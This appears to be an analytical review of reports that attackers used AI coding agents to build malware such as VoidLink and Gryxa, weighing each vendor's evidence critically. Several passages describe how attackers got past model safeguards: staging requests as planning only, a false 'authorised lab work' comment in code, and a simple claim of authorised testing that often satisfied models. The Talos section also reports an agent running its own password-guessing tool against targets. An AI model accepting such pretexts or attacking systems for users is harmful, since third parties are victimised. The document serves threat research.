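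This may explain why the TA547, AsyncRAT, Konni and Slopoly claims all concern scripts. Attackers may prefer LLMs for scripts, but the same pattern would appear if they used LLMs equally for all kinds of code and researchers could recognise the results only in scripts. Similarly, a rise in reported cases does not by itself show that more attackers are using LLMs, because researchers may have become better at recognising the signs or keener to look for them.

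### How Unit 42 chose its 405 samples

Unit 42's study used much wider criteria than code style to classify samples as AI-linked. A sample could qualify even if AI was part of only its delivery or branding, so a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its file name could count. McBroom drew the 405 samples from the company's own malware analysis service, VirusTotal and published research, and the study found only 12 of them on customers' computers.

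The 3% therefore depends on the mix of samples and is not the AI-written share of the malware that reaches victims. The 12 are distinct files rather than attacks, and one of them, an installer for a fake recipe app, turned up at more than 50 organisations.

Only some of the 12 involved a claim that an LLM wrote the malware itself. Eight were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers think was partly LLM-generated (McBroom writes seven in her text but lists eight in her table, which fits the total). McBroom wrote that the developer built the versions within six days in January 2025, which she thought suggested the use of an LLM. It might, but a programmer can also make small changes to one program and rebuild it several times in a week.

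The evidence of AI use in the other four is weaker. One was a stealer delivered through what earlier reporting called an AI-enabled infection chain. Another qualified because it came with AI-branded lures. For the recipe app and a fake Dropbox installer, McBroom gave no specific evidence that an LLM had written the code.

Although the study came out in August 2026, its endpoint records cover December 2024 to June 2025. They show that few of these samples reached Palo Alto Networks' customers in that period, but not how common AI-written malware was by mid-2026. Konni's backdoor and Slopoly both became known after June 2025.

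### Arctic Wolf's count of 22,331 files

Arctic Wolf, another security vendor, counted a far higher number, 22,331 matches, for February 2025 to February 2026. Its researchers searched malware repositories with YARA rules, which pick out files containing specified patterns. They based many of the rules on what they regarded as typical LLM output, such as tutorial-style comments, numbered task lists and emoji. Emoji in Windows batch scripts accounted for 30% of the matches. Other rules detected software that contacts an AI model as it runs, which does not show whether AI wrote the code.

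The count cannot show that the style rules work, because it includes only files that matched a rule. If a person puts emoji in a batch script, the rule still counts that script as AI-generated. Arctic Wolf did not give an error rate or say how many files it had searched. If it had searched two million human-written files, rules with a false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced 20,000 false matches.

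Arctic Wolf's researchers read 92 of the matching scripts. They chose these to cover different programming languages, unusual behaviour and distinctive markers of origin, so the 92 are not a fair sample of the rest. More than half had file names that began with "deepseek_", after the Chinese AI model. Some also contained citation markers of the kind that DeepSeek adds when it searches the web. Those markers are much better evidence than emoji, since it is hard to see why a person would type them into code. But Arctic Wolf did not report how many of the 22,331 files had them.

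Two of Arctic Wolf's other conclusions are also doubtful. Signature-based antivirus products had not detected 39% of the files, which Arctic Wolf took as a sign of evasion or newly constructed code. But some of those files may have been harmless, because people upload many kinds of suspicious-looking scripts to malware repositories. Arctic Wolf also described a surge in malware after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the monthly figures begin in February, so they include no earlier level for comparison.

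Arctic Wolf could test the same style rules on malicious scripts from before 2022, when hardly any attackers could have used an LLM. Nearly all the matches would be false alarms, and their share of the scripts searched would give a first estimate of how often human-written scripts match the rules.

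## Evidence from records of how malware was made

VoidLink is a malware framework for secretly controlling Linux computers, especially cloud servers. Check Point Research found the first samples in December 2025 and credited the developers with "a high level of technical expertise". Check Point later acknowledged that its researchers had initially thought several people had worked on the malware for months. The first report came out on 13 January 2026. Within a week, Sysdig had concluded from the style of the code that AI was involved, and Check Point had concluded the same from the developer's own files.

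### Sysdig's four clues

Sysdig, a cloud security company, examined VoidLink's compiled programs and some source code embedded in them. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published on 16 January, gave four signs of AI assistance:

- Debug messages had perfectly consistent formatting in every module.
- Decoy templates contained the name "John Doe", a placeholder that Sysdig considered typical of LLM training examples.
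- Component names all ended in the same version number, "_v3".
- Responses in JSON, a text format for structured data, followed a template that covered every possible field.

None of these clues is strong evidence. Programmers used "John Doe" as a placeholder long before LLMs existed, and the other three are all forms of uniformity, which a careful programmer could also produce.

Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%, which falls within ICD 203's range for "likely", but did not explain how it reached the figure. Its claim was also fairly modest, since in its most likely scenario a skilled Chinese-speaking developer used AI for repetitive code and personally supplied the architecture and security expertise.

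### The files on an open server

Four days later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) presented much better evidence. The malware's developer had left a server directory open to the public, exposing source code, plans and helper files from TRAE SOLO. TRAE SOLO is a coding agent, an AI system that can carry out programming tasks as well as answer questions, and is part of TRAE, a program for writing software. TRAE automatically saves key parts of the user's instructions in helper files, so these files are direct evidence that someone used an AI tool on the project.

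The developer instructed the agent in Chinese to produce a technical plan, starting from an existing architecture document and a small codebase, and not to write code or describe attack techniques at that stage. Check Point suspected this was an attempt to get around the model's safety restrictions, but thought the developer might simply have found it efficient to plan first.

The earliest plan for VoidLink, dated 27 November 2025, divided 20 weeks of work among three teams and came with detailed coding rules. Check Point's researchers saw new versions of the malware grow much faster than planned. According to a test report dated 4 December, the program was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Over seven days, that would be about 12,600 lines a day, far more than one person could write by hand. Check Point concluded that a model had generated the plan and that a single person had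 probably directed the whole project.

Check Point did not have the full conversations between the developer and the agent, so it could not tell which lines the agent wrote or how much the developer corrected. Its statement that AI wrote VoidLink "almost entirely" is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one. The evidence for a single developer is weaker, because the files show which tool was used but not who used it. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, later wrote that development seemed to be split into teams, but it may have assumed that the three teams in the plans were real.

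### Check Point's two tests

Check Point first compared the source code with the coding rules. The conventions, structure and implementation patterns matched so closely that its researchers saw "little room for doubt" that the developer had built VoidLink to those instructions. The match links the plans to the malware, but it does not show that an AI followed the rules, because companies also write coding rules for human programmers. Someone could also have written the rules to describe existing code, though the plan's early date makes that less likely.

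For the second test, the researchers gave the developer's specifications to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE and had it build the framework one stage at a time. The model produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content.

HP had run a similar test on the AsyncRAT scripts, but Check Point's was more informative because its researchers used the attacker's own documents instead of inventing a request. The test showed that the plans were detailed enough for an AI to build from. The resemblance between the two versions is weaker evidence, since a human programmer working from the same specifications would also have produced similar code. Check Point noted that such precise documentation leaves a model little room for interpretation. It gave no measure of how similar the versions were.

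The tests are most convincing alongside the helper files and the speed of development. A human team could have followed the rules, but it is very unlikely to have finished months of planned work in a week and left an AI agent's files beside the code.

### What the developer built in a week

Check Point said the developer had a first working implant, the part that runs on a victim's machine, in under a week. The end date is fairly secure because someone had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal by 4 December. The start date is less certain because it depends on the date of the plan, and the developer already had some code and an architecture document by that date.

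Nobody had publicly reported any infections when Check Point published its report, but Talos has since found victims from September 2025 to January 2026. Talos thinks the early attacks used version 1.0 and that the November plans were for version 2.0. If so, the developer spent the week rebuilding working malware, which is still fast but much less remarkable than starting from an idea. Talos also mentioned a reported development time of "around two months" but didn't explain how this fits with Check Point's week.

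Talos could not rule out that the attacks were authorised security exercises. The group using VoidLink did not seem to use AI tools in the intrusions, so the evidence of AI use covers only how the malware was made.

Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* describes a second leak, which contained source code and test versions of VoidLink's rootkit, the part that hides the malware from administrators. The rootkit went through at least four generations, and the developer made about ten attempts at one hiding function. This suggests a lot of testing, although ten attempts may not take long with an AI agent.

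Elastic's files document the malware's development, but its argument that AI wrote the code still depends mostly on style. One comment explained a step that no experienced programmer would need explained, and others listed alternative approaches in a way that looked like a model's reasoning.

### The Hacker News on the barrier to entry

The Hacker News (2026) covered Check Point's findings the same week. It presented the two kinds of evidence separately, so readers could see why Check Point had the stronger case. The article credited Sysdig with being the first to suggest that AI was used and listed the four clues, then described the leaked files and both of Check Point's tests.

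The site left out Sysdig's 70–80% estimate and Check Point's admission that it lacked the full conversations. It also didn't mention the existing codebase, so its statement that AI had turned "what was a concept into a working tool" overstates the week's progress.

The Hacker News wrote that Check Point's report "backs up" Sysdig's hypothesis. The companies agreed that AI was involved, but Sysdig thought a person had designed the malware and used AI for the routine parts, whereas Check Point thought AI had drawn up the plan and written nearly all the code.

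Near the end of the article, the site itself concluded that AI "may not equip bad actors with novel capabilities" but can "further lower the barrier of entry to cybercrime". Lakshmanan made a similar general claim in his PhantomRaven article, but the stored copy of this article has no byline.

VoidLink complicates the first half of that conclusion. The attackers' server builds the rootkit to suit each victim's version of Linux, a feature Sysdig described as unprecedented in documented malware. Nobody has established whether the developer or the model came up with the idea.

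The second half of the claim, that AI lowers the barrier to entry, has weaker support, because an expert's productivity is poor evidence of what a beginner could do. Sysdig thought VoidLink's developer already had deep knowledge of Linux and practical experience of simulated attacks. Check Point also presented VoidLink as a case of AI used by a capable developer, in contrast to earlier AI-generated malware from inexperienced criminals. If they are right, AI saved an expert time and perhaps made colleagues unnecessary. The site made that point too, writing that a single person could now build complex systems quickly.

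The developer's skill is not certain either. Sysdig judged it partly from technically precise Chinese comments and knowledge of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but an LLM could have supplied both. Elastic also examined the rootkit's Chinese comments and took their tutorial style as a sign of an LLM. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing thought the labels and debug messages left in the finished implant pointed to "minimal human review".

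Elastic argued that someone who understood the concepts behind a kernel rootkit but could not program one unaided could now build one with an LLM. That would support The Hacker News's conclusion, and the barrier may well have fallen. But VoidLink does not show this, because Elastic did not establish that its developer was such a person. Elastic's best evidence of human involvement was that someone had tested the code on real systems, which does not show how well that person could program.

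### Gryxa's change history

Gryxa is a Windows toolkit that gives an attacker lasting remote access and steals passwords saved in browsers. The security company ReliaQuest reported it on 31 August 2026, according to Securonix, another security company. The attacker had kept the code in a public repository, which records each set of changes as a "commit". ReliaQuest's *Gryxa* says that most commits listed a commercial AI coding agent as co-author.

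ReliaQuest considered this its strongest evidence. A co-author label is easy to add or delete, but an attacker has little reason to add a false one, especially to most commits. The label does not show how much of a commit the agent wrote, which could be the whole change or a small correction.

The repository also contained a rules file for the agent, handover notes between sessions and 35 write-ups of failed installations. Later commits fixed problems described in those write-ups, so the records show how the attacker developed the toolkit as well as which tool helped. A commit with code meant to defeat a Chrome password protection came about an hour after the first mention of that protection. ReliaQuest gave less weight to this speed, warning that the attacker might have worked on the problem for longer, and it had not checked whether the code worked.

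ReliaQuest called the agent "jailbroken" (meaning that the attacker had got around its safety restrictions) mainly because a comment in two scripts falsely described them as authorised lab or competition work. That reading is plausible, but ReliaQuest had no prompts or transcripts, so it could not tell whether the agent had ever refused a request or whether the comment had led it to comply.

The Gryxa case links AI-assisted code to an actual attack more strongly than the earlier cases based on style. The attacker's management console listed 324 computers, 69 of them online, and one was a machine ReliaQuest had investigated. ReliaQuest cautioned that not all 324 were confirmed victims.

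It is also better evidence than VoidLink for a lower barrier to entry, because ReliaQuest thought the attacker appeared to have no real development experience and no team. That assessment is tentative. Thirty-five failed installations would fit a beginner, but experienced programmers also have failures, and some of them keep notes.

The Hacker News does not appear to have covered Gryxa. *AI helped build Gryxa malware operation, report says* (Lagonsin, 2026) repeats the warning about the 324 computers but omits ReliaQuest's admission that it had no prompts or transcripts.

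### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Prompt logs can fill that gap, because they record what a person asked an AI tool to do and often what it did in response. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs that Talos collected from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

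The logs are particularly useful for judging skill. One person built a bulk-email platform with instructions as short as "u do it", leaving the AI to inspect the server, choose a method and make the changes. Talos judged this person an experienced email operator but a novice-to-intermediate programmer. AI let someone who knew the business build software that would otherwise have needed a programmer. But a substantial share of the sessions was spent fixing problems that the AI's earlier changes had introduced.

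Logs can also record refusals and failures, which rarely leave traces in finished malware. Models' replies sometimes included requests for proof that a test was authorised, but a simple assurance often sufficed. In one operation, the AI ran a password-guessing tool it had written, and the log recorded about 1.9 million attempts and no successful logins.

Even with such logs, researchers cannot always connect the AI to the attack. Talos found an operation that had made money by mining cryptocurrency on hijacked computers. The attacker's server held AI conversations, but they were about general administration and programming, and none directly linked the AI to the mining tools. An analyst who had not seen the text of the conversations might easily have assumed that the AI wrote those tools.

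In another case, Talos had the attacker's instructions to the AI, the resulting tools, and files apparently taken from 54 targets, but no record of a conversation. This evidence supports the conclusion that AI helped build a system for stealing credentials, but gives little detail about which problems the AI solved and which the attacker solved.

Several users told the AI that they were doing authorised testing, and Talos often could not tell from the logs whether this was true. Talos did not say how many logs it had collected, and the collection includes only people careless enough to expose them. More careful attackers may use AI differently, so the cases cannot show how common any kind of use is.

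Biasini and his co-authors concluded that how much AI could help attackers depended largely on their existing skill. Novices could make working malicious tools but struggled to improve them, while advanced users achieved far more. This partly supports The Hacker News's claim about the barrier to entry, though making a tool is only part of a successful attack.

Axios reported this difference between novices and experts, but it described the attacker in the credential-theft case only as a novice-to-intermediate software developer. It left out Talos's judgment that the same person was an intermediate "systems and threat operator", so its readers could credit AI with more of the result than Talos did. The Hacker News does not appear to have covered the logs.
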